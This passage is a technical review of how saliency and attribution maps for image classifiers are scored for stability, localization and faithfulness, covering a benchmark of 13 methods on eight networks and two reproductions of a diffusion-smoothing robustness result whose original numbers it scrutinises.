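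Kurek and colleagues attacked each image with PGD, then computed the map and compared it with the original object mask. The mIoU is hard to interpret here because the class predicted after the attack may have nothing to do with the object. For example, the network may classify a goldfish as a "tennis ball", and the map is then computed for that class. A low mIoU may mean that the attack ruined the map, or that the map correctly shows evidence for a tennis ball in the background. A high mIoU may mean that the network mistook the orange fish for a ball, or that the method highlights the most prominent object whatever the class.

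If the map is computed for the true class, the mask at least belongs to the class being explained, even if the network no longer predicts it. Raw attention and Rollout don't allow a choice of target class, but their maps can still change because the attack alters the attention weights.

The positive perturbation test is harder to adapt to attacked images, because it measures accuracy against the true label. Suppose PGD leaves only 5% of the images correctly classified. If accuracy stays at 5% as pixels are removed, the area under the accuracy curve is 0.04, or 0.05 after dividing by the curve's width. Lower is better in this test, so a random pixel ranking on attacked images would beat the 0.17 that TA achieved on clean ones. In the negative test, where higher is better, every method would score poorly for the same reason.

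Accuracy may also rise during the test. Removing the pixels that support "tennis ball" can restore the prediction "goldfish", which counts against a map that correctly ranked those pixels highest. This also happens on a small scale with ordinary misclassified images, and it may help explain why TA did slightly better in Chefer's positive test when it explained the true class (16.0%) than when it explained the predicted one (17.0%). Masking also deletes the adversarial changes at the removed pixels, so the network may recover the correct prediction even when pixels are removed in random order.

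A simple fix is to measure how often the network keeps the prediction it made on the attacked image, instead of how often it is correct. Agreement then starts at 100%, and a drop means that the removed pixels supported that prediction. Deletion works the same way if it tracks the probability of "tennis ball", the network's prediction on the attacked image. If it tracks the probability of "goldfish" instead, almost any map gets an excellent score because PGD has already pushed that probability towards zero.

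## Scoring stability, and whether the metrics agree

A stability score compares the map of an image with the map of a slightly changed copy, whereas mask scores and removal tests evaluate one map at a time. The same stability formulas apply whether the change is adversarial or random, but different formulas sometimes rank the same pairs of maps differently by how much they differ.

### Comparing two maps

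Top-k overlap considers only the $k$ pixels with the highest attribution. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, write it as

$$\frac{|S_k \cap T_k|}{k}$$

where $S_k$ is the set of top pixels before the change and $T_k$ the set after it. Rank correlation uses the order of all the pixels. Spearman's $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of values, and Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pixel pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Cosine similarity treats each map as a long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it ignores overall brightness.

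Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from image processing. It slides a small window over both maps, computes

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2}$$

from the means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of the two maps $a$ and $b$ inside the window, and averages over all windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and so do two blank ones. If 80% of the windows are blank in both maps, SSIM is about 0.8 even when the rest have nothing in common.

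The table compares an attribution map for a row of eight pixels, (4, 9, 5, 8, 3, 2, 1, 0), with three altered versions. The two highest values in the original are at pixels 2 and 4. The first version moves every value one pixel to the right and the last value to the front, so the top two are at pixels 3 and 5. The second swaps the two peaks with the last two pixels, so the top two are at pixels 7 and 8. The third halves every value. SSIM here uses the whole row as one window and omits the constants. Relative change is the Euclidean norm of the difference between the maps divided by the norm of the original.

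| Score | Shifted one pixel | Peaks moved to the end | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap, one pixel of tolerance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | 0.50 | −0.76 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.77 | 0.35 | 1 |
| SSIM | 0.35 | −0.81 | 0.64 |
| Relative change (lower is better) | 0.69 | 1.14 | 0.50 |

Top-2 overlap is 0 for both the small shift and the complete relocation. SSIM and relative change also penalise the halved map, unless the code rescales both maps first.

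Scores with the same name can have different scales. In the shifted map, 19 of the 28 pixel pairs keep their order, so Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.36. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes the same measure as the proportion of pairs in the same order, which would be 0.68. The meaning of a top-$k$ overlap score also depends on $k$. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports overlap for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25% of features. Two unrelated maps overlap on average by that same percentage, so a score of 0.25 is chance level for the top 25% of features and five times chance for the top 5%.

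### Max-sensitivity and relative stability

Max-sensitivity draws $N$ small random changes $\delta_i$ to the image and keeps the largest relative change in the map $M$:

$$\max_{i=1,\dots,N} \frac{\|M(x+\delta_i) - M(x)\|}{\|M(x)\|}$$

Zero means that the map never moved, and there is no upper limit. Drawing more samples can only raise the score.

Relative stability also takes into account how much the input changed. It considers nearby images $x'$ with the same predicted class and computes

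$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{M(x')-M(x)}{M(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x'-x}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

with the inner divisions running pixel by pixel and a small $\epsilon_{\min}$ to keep the denominator above zero. Other versions put the change in the network's internal representation or in its output in the denominator. The output version goes some way towards meeting an objection from Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, who argue that the current notion of robustness largely ignores differences in the model's outputs. The pixel-by-pixel division has an awkward side effect, though. An attribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as a relative change of 10, while one that doubles from 0.5 to 1 counts as 1, so the faintest pixels can dominate the score.

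### Are small shifts harmless?

Kamath and colleagues object that top-k overlap counts a shift of one or two pixels as a failure and so makes random noise look like a strong attack. Their alternative counts a top pixel as a match if it lies within $w$ pixels of a top pixel in the other map. They tested it on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, comparing the top 1,000 pixels before and after randomly raising or lowering the image's pixel values. With a tolerance of three pixels, average overlap rose from 0.38 to 0.79 for the plain gradient and from 0.26 to 0.71 for Integrated Gradients, but only from 0.10 to 0.25 for LRP.

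The objection is sound, as the shifted row of eight pixels shows, but the tolerance also raises the score of two unrelated maps. With a tolerance of three pixels, a top pixel counts as a match if the other map has a top pixel anywhere in the 7 by 7 square around it. If 1,000 top pixels were placed at random in a 227 by 227 image, these squares would cover about 61% of it, so two unrelated speckled maps would score around 0.6 instead of 0.02. Part of the plain gradient's improvement therefore comes from a more lenient test. Kamath and colleagues also propose selecting top pixels that are not close neighbours. This spreads the pixels out, so their squares tend to cover even more of the image, and LRP's score rises to 0.75.

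In one survey, people compared attribution maps of flower photographs before and after a perturbation, and 70% of the answers were counted as agreeing with the new, tolerant score. That count includes people who found the two maps dissimilar but thought both related to the image. Only a preference for the original map counted as agreement with top-k overlap, so the survey favored the tolerant score.

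The attacks they scored were not designed to defeat the tolerant measure. When they rebuilt one to target it, the new attack was less effective than the old one, even by that measure. The search had evidently failed to find the strongest perturbation, so the high scores are an optimistic estimate of robustness. Whether a three-pixel shift is harmless also depends on the use. It hardly matters for a dog that fills the frame, but it could move the peak off a small lesion.

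### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The largest recent comparison of stability across architectures is the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. They applied 13 attribution methods to eight pretrained networks, using a fixed set of 1,000 ImageNet validation images with object masks. The networks were ResNet-50; ViT-B/16; Swin-B; PVT-v2, which shrinks the keys and values before computing attention; MaxViT-S, which combines local windows with a sparse grid across the whole image; MobileViT-v2, which combines convolutions and attention; and two sizes of EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a linear formula that takes less compute.

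GradientSHAP averages gradients over random baselines. Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records how far the class probability drops. RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the score its masked image receives. Rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16.

The table gives average max-sensitivity, where lower is more stable.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | MaxViT-S | MobileViT-v2 | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 |
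|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.91 | 3.29 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 16.41 | 73.49 | 0.86 | 3.07 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
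| GradientSHAP | 0.96 | 1.42 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.19 | 1.70 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.74 | 0.23 | 1.17 | 1.68 |
| Rollout | – | 0.09 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.93 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Occlusion | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
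| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 3.18 | 1.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 |

These scores come from three small random perturbations per image. The perturbations were not optimised to change the map, so the table provides little evidence about explanation attacks. The main run also used a single random seed, which matters most for methods that add noise themselves.

A constant map would score a perfect 0 here, and the results on ViT-B/16 suggest that this problem arises in practice. The three most stable methods, Rollout, RISE and SmoothGrad, also produced the least concentrated maps. Rollout's highest pixel fell inside the object's bounding box on 64% of images, against 61% for a random point, so its stable maps give almost no information about where the object is. Relative change also favours flat maps directly. Adding 10 to every value in both the original and the shifted row of eight pixels reduces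 their relative change from 0.69 to 0.24, although the difference between them stays the same.

### Localization and faithfulness in the same benchmark

On Swin-B, the same Grad-CAM maps scored 1.00 in the pointing game but only 0.51 in the energy-based version. The pointing game used only each map's highest pixel and tested it against bounding boxes, which covered 59% of the image on average. The energy-based version used the objects' exact outlines, which covered 18%. The score of 0.51 is therefore nearly three times the level expected by chance, while 1.00 is less than twice the chance level for the pointing game. Grad-CAM located the objects on Swin-B, but its coarse 7-by-7 grid could not trace their outlines.

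VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks by the energy-based score. In the pointing game, it beat Grad-CAM on three networks and tied on one.

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings of methods do not transfer between architectures. They found an average Spearman correlation of 0.35 between the pointing-game rankings on any two networks, and their published scores give the same figure. Without the two EfficientViT networks, however, the average is 0.63, and between those two and the other six it is about zero. The energy-based scores, available for six methods, show the same split more clearly, with an average of 0.37 over all eight networks and 0.79 without EfficientViT. For max-sensitivity, the average over all eight is 0.38. EfficientViT's linear attention seems to account for much of the failure to transfer, which makes the general conclusion a little too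 broad.

Grad-CAM fares worst, with an energy-based score of 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2, not far above that of a random map. Nishankar and colleagues found that the model's final feature maps were much flatter than Swin's on 20 images, which may explain why Grad-CAM's peak lands in the wrong place.

Faithfulness correlation did not separate the methods. It replaces a random subset of 224 pixels, records the drop in the network's score and the total attribution of those pixels, repeats this 20 times and correlates the two lists. Every average correlation lay between −0.072 and 0.085. The Friedman test, which checks whether methods keep a consistent order across the eight networks, gave p = 0.57. Correlating 20 pairs of unrelated numbers typically gives a spread of about 0.23, and the spread between images was 0.22 to 0.25. The correlations therefore look much like noise, perhaps because 224 pixels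 are less than half a percent of the image and removing them barely affects the prediction. Nishankar and colleagues tried only this setting, so the result may not apply to others.

Another faithfulness score, which removes 448 pixels at a time, was inconclusive (p = 0.055 after correction for testing five metrics). Pointing game, max-sensitivity and concentration showed clear differences between the methods, but with eight networks the test could confirm only the largest ones. SmoothGrad had the best average rank in the pointing game and RISE in max-sensitivity.

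Two details in the tables suggest that some of these averages cover far fewer than the stated 1,000 images. First, all 33 pointing-game scores on PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are even hundredths, such as 0.62, 0.64 and 0.88. A run on 50 images can produce only even hundredths, while about half the scores from 1,000 images should be odd. Second, the average faithfulness correlations vary by about 0.03, roughly the chance variation expected with 50 images. With 1,000 images, it should be about 0.007. Real differences between networks could explain the larger variation in the correlations, but could hardly explain the even scores. The per-image outputs would show how many images were used.

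The timings may also be unreliable. Occlusion's 11 seconds per image is believable, but SmoothGrad was faster than a single plain gradient (21 milliseconds against 32), even though it averages many gradients.

### A mean of 18.1 and a median of 2.0

Grad-CAM++ has an average max-sensitivity of 17.18 on ViT-B/16, compared with 1.94 for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM++ formula has a denominator that can pass through zero, so a few extreme images could be inflating its average. Nishankar and colleagues reran both methods on 100 images and published the medians as well as the means.

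| Network | Grad-CAM, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, median (mean) | Worst image, Grad-CAM++ | Images with a constant Grad-CAM++ map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 (0.32) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 (0.27) | 2.03 (18.1) | 523 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.6 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.77 (1.53) | 11.5 | 78 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 (1.49) | 0.71 (276) | 23,000 | 16 |

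On ViT-B/16, the median max-sensitivity is about 2, while the mean is about 18. If the mean covers the 88 images with a usable map, the worst image alone adds about 6 to it. Grad-CAM++ is clearly less stable than Grad-CAM on this network, by a factor of 8 using the median and 67 using the mean. On EfficientViT-B1, Grad-CAM++ is slightly more stable by the median but about 185 times less stable by the mean, almost all of which comes from a single image.

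On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ returned a constant map for 78 of the 100 images, so its median of 0.77 describes at most the other 22. If the code had counted the constant maps as perfectly stable, the median would have been excellent even though the method failed on most images.

The value of 523 is also impossible if every map is scaled to run from 0 to 1 before scoring, as Nishankar and colleagues say they do. The difference between two such maps of 224 by 224 pixels has a Euclidean length of at most 224, and the original map has a length of at least 1, so the relative change cannot exceed 224. The rerun probably compared maps on some other scale. If so, a map that kept its pattern but became hundreds of times brighter would also get a very high score.

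Plain Grad-CAM's mean score on ViT-B/16 also changed between the two runs, from 1.94 in the main run to 0.27 in the rerun. This is a sevenfold drop with the same method and network. Nishankar and colleagues attribute it to different code and a different target layer, but they describe the layer in the same words for both runs. The remaining explanations are different code and a smaller set of images.

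### Disagreement with the maps held fixed

Scoring the same maps with different metrics shows how much disagreement the metric causes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) used maps from four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network. The network was a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10, so the scores are dated, but the design is still instructive.

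One study removed up to 100 pixels from each of 10,000 images, most relevant first, and tracked the network's confidence. Gradient times input ranked first when the pixels were replaced with the dataset's mean colour, but SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, ranked first when they were replaced with random colours. Removing the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking, and an edge detector shared the top places. Since an edge detector doesn't use the network at all, its high score makes the test a poor guide to what the network used. The result is partly explained by the large plain areas that edge detectors rank lowest, because replacing these with the mean colour removes little information.

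In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) widened the comparison to 40 removal setups on 100 ImageNet images. The setups combined five ways of filling in the removed regions, four region sizes and two differently trained versions of ResNet-50. They produced 17 different rankings of the methods when the most relevant regions were removed first, and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. The researchers point out that someone could favour a particular method by choosing the setup that suits it. Most of this disagreement comes from the metric's settings, but some comes from the network, because changing its weights also changes the maps.

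Their explanation starts from a random removal order, for which the area under the probability curve is $R$. Removing the most relevant regions first can lower the area by at most $R$, and removing the least relevant first can raise it by at most $1-R$. If a harsh fill makes the network fail almost at once, so that $R$ is 0.1, the first test has little room to distinguish good maps from bad ones, while the second has plenty. With a gentle fill and $R$ at 0.9, the reverse is true. Subtracting the first area from the second gives a score whose maximum is 1 whatever the fill.

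This combined score produced only 7 different rankings across the 40 setups, and the remaining differences were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across setups fell from 0.011 to 0.0005. These results are strong evidence that the original disagreement came from the settings. They don't prove that the combined score measures faithfulness, since a metric can be consistently wrong.

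### Testing the metric itself

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a framework for testing metrics without knowing the correct map. It adds noise to the image or to the network's weights. A metric's scores and rankings should stay much the same when the noise is too weak to change the prediction, and its scores should get worse when the noise is strong enough to change it. The framework averages four such checks into a number from 0 to 1.

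Of ten metrics tested on ImageNet, faithfulness correlation had the lowest average score (0.48) and a removal test had the highest (0.70). After weak noise, the three attribution methods in the ImageNet test kept their rank under faithfulness correlation about a third of the time, as often as they would if shuffled at random. The metric's failure in the August 2026 benchmark is therefore not specific to transformers or to that run.

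Max-sensitivity averaged 0.61. Its rankings held in more than 90% of comparisons after weak noise, but in one of the two tests with strong noise, the resulting maps scored as less stable in only 2.3% of cases. Maps from a badly disrupted computation can evidently be at least as stable as maps from an intact one, so a high stability score does not indicate that the network still works.

### When rankings differ from image to image

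Some disagreement is harder to attribute to either the maps or the metric. Tomsett and colleagues also used Krippendorff's $\alpha$ to check whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. An $\alpha$ of 1 means complete agreement between images, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 when the edge detector was excluded. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as a sign of unreliability.

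An average over 10,000 images can still be precise when $\alpha$ is this low, and the averages in this study had very narrow error margins. But the method with the best average may not give the best map for a particular image, and a doctor looking at one scan needs to know which method is best for that scan.

Tomsett and colleagues interpret the low values as a weakness of the metrics. The scores varied by class, so the low values could also mean that one method works better on frogs and another on trucks. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) tries to raise $\alpha$ by changing how the classifier is trained, which treats the model as part of the problem. Deciding among these explanations for the low values would require images whose correct saliency map is known. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create such images with simple rules, but this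 worked only with very simple models, and the results did not match those from their CIFAR-10 network.

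## One robustness result and two attempts to reproduce it

In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that a vision transformer's attribution maps stay accurate under a PGD attack if the image first goes through Denoised Diffusion Smoothing (DDS). DDS adds Gaussian noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model before the transformer classifies the result. The paper was a spotlight poster at the machine learning conference ICML. Two teams published attempts to reproduce it in 2025, and both concluded that its main claims hold. However, Kurek and colleagues obtained scores for the undefended methods that were often far from the original ones, and they ranked those methods differently.

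### The original experiment

Hu's team tested three pretrained transformers (ViT, DeiT and Swin). They compared maps with object masks from ImageNet-Segmentation, COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and Cityscapes (street scenes). They scored the maps by pixel accuracy, mIoU and mAP, as in the 2021 protocol of Chefer and colleagues. They also ran positive and negative perturbation tests under attacks with radii from 0 to 32/255.

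The default attack was PGD with a radius of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, which are also the defaults in Torchattacks. It targets the model's prediction, so any damage to the map is a side effect. An appendix gives different step sizes, with 1.6/255 (a fifth of the radius) for ImageNet and COCO, and 250 steps of 1/125 of the radius for Cityscapes. In each case the steps add up to at least 16/255, enough to move a colour value across the whole allowed range. The choice of step size may therefore matter little, but anyone rebuilding the experiment has to make it.

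The five baselines were raw attention, Rollout, Grad-CAM, LRP and Transformer Attribution (TA), all without DDS. Only TA was also tested with DDS, so only the comparison between TA with and without DDS isolates the effect of the defence.

Some baselines are hard to rebuild from the paper. Hu and colleagues used raw attention from the first layer, which they considered more faithful than deeper layers, while Kurek's team used the last layer. Hu's team also reported Rollout and TA scores for Swin without describing how they adapted these methods to a model with no class token.

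They concluded that TA with DDS outperformed the other methods on every metric and architecture. On ImageNet-Segmentation with the ViT, for example, DDS raised TA's pixel accuracy under attack from 0.73 to 0.76.

### A rebuild from a demonstration notebook

Kurek and colleagues worked from a public notebook by one of the original authors. The notebook extends the 2021 code of Chefer and colleagues and draws example heatmaps, but it computes no scores. Kurek's team took the 2021 code, which does include the scoring, and added PGD and DDS as the notebook does. The main settings compare as follows.

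| Setting | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Models | ViT, DeiT, Swin | ViT, DeiT |
| Object masks | ImageNet-Segmentation, COCO, Cityscapes | ImageNet-Segmentation |
| PGD radius and steps | 8/255, 10 steps | 8/255, 10 steps |
| PGD step size on ImageNet | 2/255 in the main text, 1.6/255 in the appendix | 2/255 |
| Layer for raw attention | First | Last |
| DDS noise level | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Noisy copies per image in DDS | 100,000 as an example, 10 in a timing test | 2 |

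They left out COCO and Cityscapes because they had neither the experiment scripts nor the trained models, and training new models would have taken too much computation. They used only one random seed, 44, which makes the run easier to repeat but doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

For the positive and negative perturbation tests, they randomly sampled 4,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images because computing maps for all 50,000 would have taken too long. They used only the ViT in these tests and dropped Grad-CAM and LRP, citing the two methods' long runtimes and ordinary results elsewhere. Their warning that results from 4,000 images are not fully representative seems overcautious, because a random sample of this size estimates an accuracy with a standard error below one percentage point.

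The notebook was easy to rerun. With the original settings, it produced heatmaps that Kurek's team described as very similar or nearly identical to the published ones. The team first ran into difficulties with the experiments for which they had no scripts.

### Attacked scores side by side

The table gives the scores for the ViT on ImageNet-Segmentation under the default attack.

| Method | Pixel accuracy, original | Pixel accuracy, rebuilt | mIoU, original | mIoU, rebuilt | mAP, original | mAP, rebuilt |
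|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Rollout | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| TA | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| TA with DDS | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The claim about DDS held in the rebuilt experiment, where DDS raised TA's pixel accuracy from 0.73 to 0.77, a slightly larger gain than in the original. It raised mIoU by 0.06 and mAP by 0.03, compared with 0.03 for each in the original. On DeiT, pixel accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.79, a much larger gain than the original's rise from 0.74 to 0.77.

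The strength of this evidence for robustness depends on what the attacker knew. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the model, but they did not say whether PGD in this test computed its gradients through the denoiser or only through the transformer. Kurek's team applied the attack first and then ran the model with or without DDS, which suggests that their PGD targeted the transformer alone. If so, PGD was not optimising for perturbations that would survive denoising, and an attacker who knew about DDS might do more damage.

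Agreement is much weaker for the undefended baselines. Pixel accuracy differs by at most 0.05, but mIoU differs by up to 0.20 and mAP by up to 0.24, both for LRP. In their abstract, Kurek and colleagues call the discrepancies minor, which is fair for pixel accuracy but hardly for mIoU or mAP.

The order of the methods did not hold either. From best to worst, the order on all three original scores is TA, LRP, Grad-CAM, Rollout and raw attention. Kurek's team report the order TA, Rollout, Grad-CAM, LRP and raw attention, which is their order by pixel accuracy. By mIoU and mAP, LRP comes last, and TA and Rollout are equal to two decimals, though the text puts TA slightly behind Rollout on mIoU and slightly ahead on mAP. Spearman's rank correlation between the original and rebuilt orders is 0.6 for pixel accuracy and about −0.05 for each of the other two scores. Five methods are too few for a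 precise estimate, but a reader choosing an undefended method would find LRP second best in the original paper and last on two of the three scores in the reproduction.

In the perturbation tests, Kurek's team found the same ranking of methods and the same general trends as the original, and TA again did better with DDS. The areas under the curves did not match exactly, and a larger attack radius made less difference than in the original.

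It is unclear whether these tests removed pixels from the attacked images or the clean ones. Elsewhere in the paper, the attack brought accuracy to zero, so on attacked images the area in the positive test would probably be close to zero for any map. But in a test of DDS's components, Hu's team reported an area under attack of 38.13% without DDS and 15.29% with it. The 38.13% figure suggests that they masked clean images or that the attack in this test was much weaker.

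### Grad-CAM scores that are higher under attack

Both teams reported higher pixel accuracy for Grad-CAM under attack than Chefer and colleagues had reported without an attack. The next table includes TA for comparison.

| Method and condition | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, no attack, 2021 paper | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM, attacked, original | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
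| Grad-CAM, attacked, rebuilt | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| TA, no attack, 2021 paper | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| TA, attacked, original | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| TA, attacked, rebuilt | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

A higher score under attack is possible, because PGD changes the predicted class and the map for the new class may happen to cover more of the object. An average increase over thousands of images would be strange, though, and part of the difference may come from the set-ups rather than the attack.

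Kurek and colleagues checked the Grad-CAM code and found all three implementations identical. For the original study, they could check only the public notebook, because they never obtained the code behind the published scores. They suggested that hardware might account for differences of up to 0.03, which would be enough to explain the difference in their own Grad-CAM scores. When they reran Grad-CAM without an attack, its pixel accuracy was again above the 2021 figure, so the attack doesn't explain all of the increase. They could not explain the much higher scores that Hu's team reported.

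Other methods besides Grad-CAM are affected. By mIoU, every attacked baseline in the original study scored at least as high as its unattacked counterpart in the 2021 paper. Raw attention scored 0.54 attacked and 0.46 unattacked, Rollout 0.56 and 0.55, and LRP 0.60 and 0.33, while TA scored 0.62 in both. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that the attack harmed none of the maps and left DDS nothing to repair.

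### Constant steps in the original table

Kurek's team noticed something else about the original scores. These are the pixel accuracies for the three transformers on ImageNet-Segmentation.

| Method | ViT | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Rollout | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| TA | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
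| TA with DDS | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In all seven segmentation columns of the original table, which cover three datasets and three kinds of score, each baseline is exactly 0.02 above the one before it, and DDS is 0.03 above the last baseline. DeiT is always 0.01 above ViT, and Swin is 0.01 above DeiT. The eighth column, classification accuracy, has the same pattern, except that the baselines are 0.01 apart.

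Given the eight starting values for raw attention on the ViT, these steps predict all but two of the 144 scores in the full table. Both exceptions are for DeiT with TA and DDS on COCO, where the pattern would give a pixel accuracy of 0.92 and an mIoU of 0.82. The table has 0.89 and 0.79, the same as for TA without DDS.

The pattern also extends across metrics, with mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation always 0.11 below pixel accuracy and mAP always 0.17 above it. In the rebuilt experiment, the ViT's pixel accuracies, taken in the same order, change by +0.08, −0.05, −0.01 and +0.07 from one baseline to the next, and the gap between pixel accuracy and mIoU ranges from 0.19 to 0.26. Rounding to two decimals can hide small irregularities, but it could not make steps this uneven look constant. Kurek and colleagues describe the pattern without explaining it, and the published numbers are not enough to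 determine how it arose.

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with attack radii of 9/255 and 10/255 in an appendix table, where the constant steps do not appear. At 9/255, the ViT's pixel accuracies on ImageNet are 0.50, 0.56, 0.49, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.64, in the same order of methods. DDS also helped less consistently. Across the two radii, three models and three datasets, it improved TA's segmentation scores in 35 of 54 comparisons, lowered them in 18 and left one unchanged. For the ViT on ImageNet at 9/255, TA with DDS had the lowest mAP of all six entries. The accompanying text nevertheless states that TA with DDS outperforms every baseline on all three datasets.

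The drop between the two tables is also steep. TA's pixel accuracy on the ViT is 0.73 at a radius of 8/255, 0.56 at 9/255 and 0.50 at 10/255. If the unattacked score was close to the 0.80 in the 2021 paper, accuracy fell by about 0.07 between no perturbation and 8/255, then by 0.17 between 8/255 and 9/255.

### Checks on the original numbers

Pixel accuracy sets an upper limit on mIoU when both come from the same thresholded maps and there are only two classes, object and background. Suppose a share $a$ of all pixels is correct. The mean of the two overlaps is highest when the correct pixels divide evenly between object and background, which gives

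$$\text{mIoU} \le \frac{a/2}{1-a/2} = \frac{a}{2-a}$$

With a pixel accuracy of 0.73, mIoU can therefore be at most 0.57. For TA under attack, the original mIoU is 0.62 and the rebuilt mIoU is 0.52. In all 18 original pairs of scores for ImageNet-Segmentation, mIoU exceeds the limit by 0.03 to 0.06. Every pair from Kurek's team stays within it, as do the 2021 scores.

The limit assumes that the code adds up the pixels of all images before dividing. If the code averages per-image scores instead, mean mIoU can somewhat exceed the limit when accuracy varies widely between images. But it can't exceed mean pixel accuracy, because no image can have an mIoU above its pixel accuracy. For Grad-CAM on the ViT at 9/255, the appendix table lists an mIoU of 0.50, above the pixel accuracy of 0.49. Hu's team may have used a different threshold or definition for mIoU. Until someone can check their code,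 it is unclear whether the Grad-CAM figures of 0.42 and 0.58 are comparable.

The classification accuracies raise a different problem. For the ViT under the default attack, the original table lists 0.78 for raw attention, 0.79 for Rollout, 0.80 for Grad-CAM, 0.81 for LRP and 0.82 for TA. With the same images and the same attack, all five accuracies should be identical, because each method maps a prediction the network has already made and doesn't alter the network. Kurek's team left this column out of their comparison, saying that the paper's methodology never defines it.

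Other parts of the paper have very different accuracies for an undefended model. In an appendix table comparing defences at several radii, the model with TA and no defence classifies 95.74% of clean images correctly and 0% at a radius of 8/255. In the test of DDS's components, accuracy under attack is 92.1% with both the noise and the denoising removed. For a standard network under PGD with full access to its gradients, a value near zero is the most believable of the three.

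The 0% probably comes from a sample of only 47 images, because every percentage in that table is a multiple of 1/47, rounded or cut to two decimals. For example, 95.74% is 45 of 47 images, and the 82.97% for TA with DDS at 8/255 is 39 of 47. Even with so few images, 39 correct predictions against none is overwhelming evidence that DDS protected the prediction against this attack. The sample is too small for finer comparisons, such as between DDS at 82.97% and an older diffusion-based defence at 80.85%, which differ by one image.

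### Missing scripts and an unanswered request

When Kurek's team began, the original paper listed no official code repository. The public notebook lacked most of the experiment scripts and differed from the paper in several places. For instance, the paper specifies one noise level for DDS, but the level varies from cell to cell in the notebook.

The paper was also imprecise about how many noisy copies of each image DDS should process and combine. It suggests many repetitions, with 100,000 as an example. At the paper's speed of 0.32 seconds per copy, that would take almost nine hours per image, which is impractical for thousands of images. Kurek's team used two copies because the notebook did. For COCO and Cityscapes, they also found too little information about how the original team had trained the transformers and set up the tasks.

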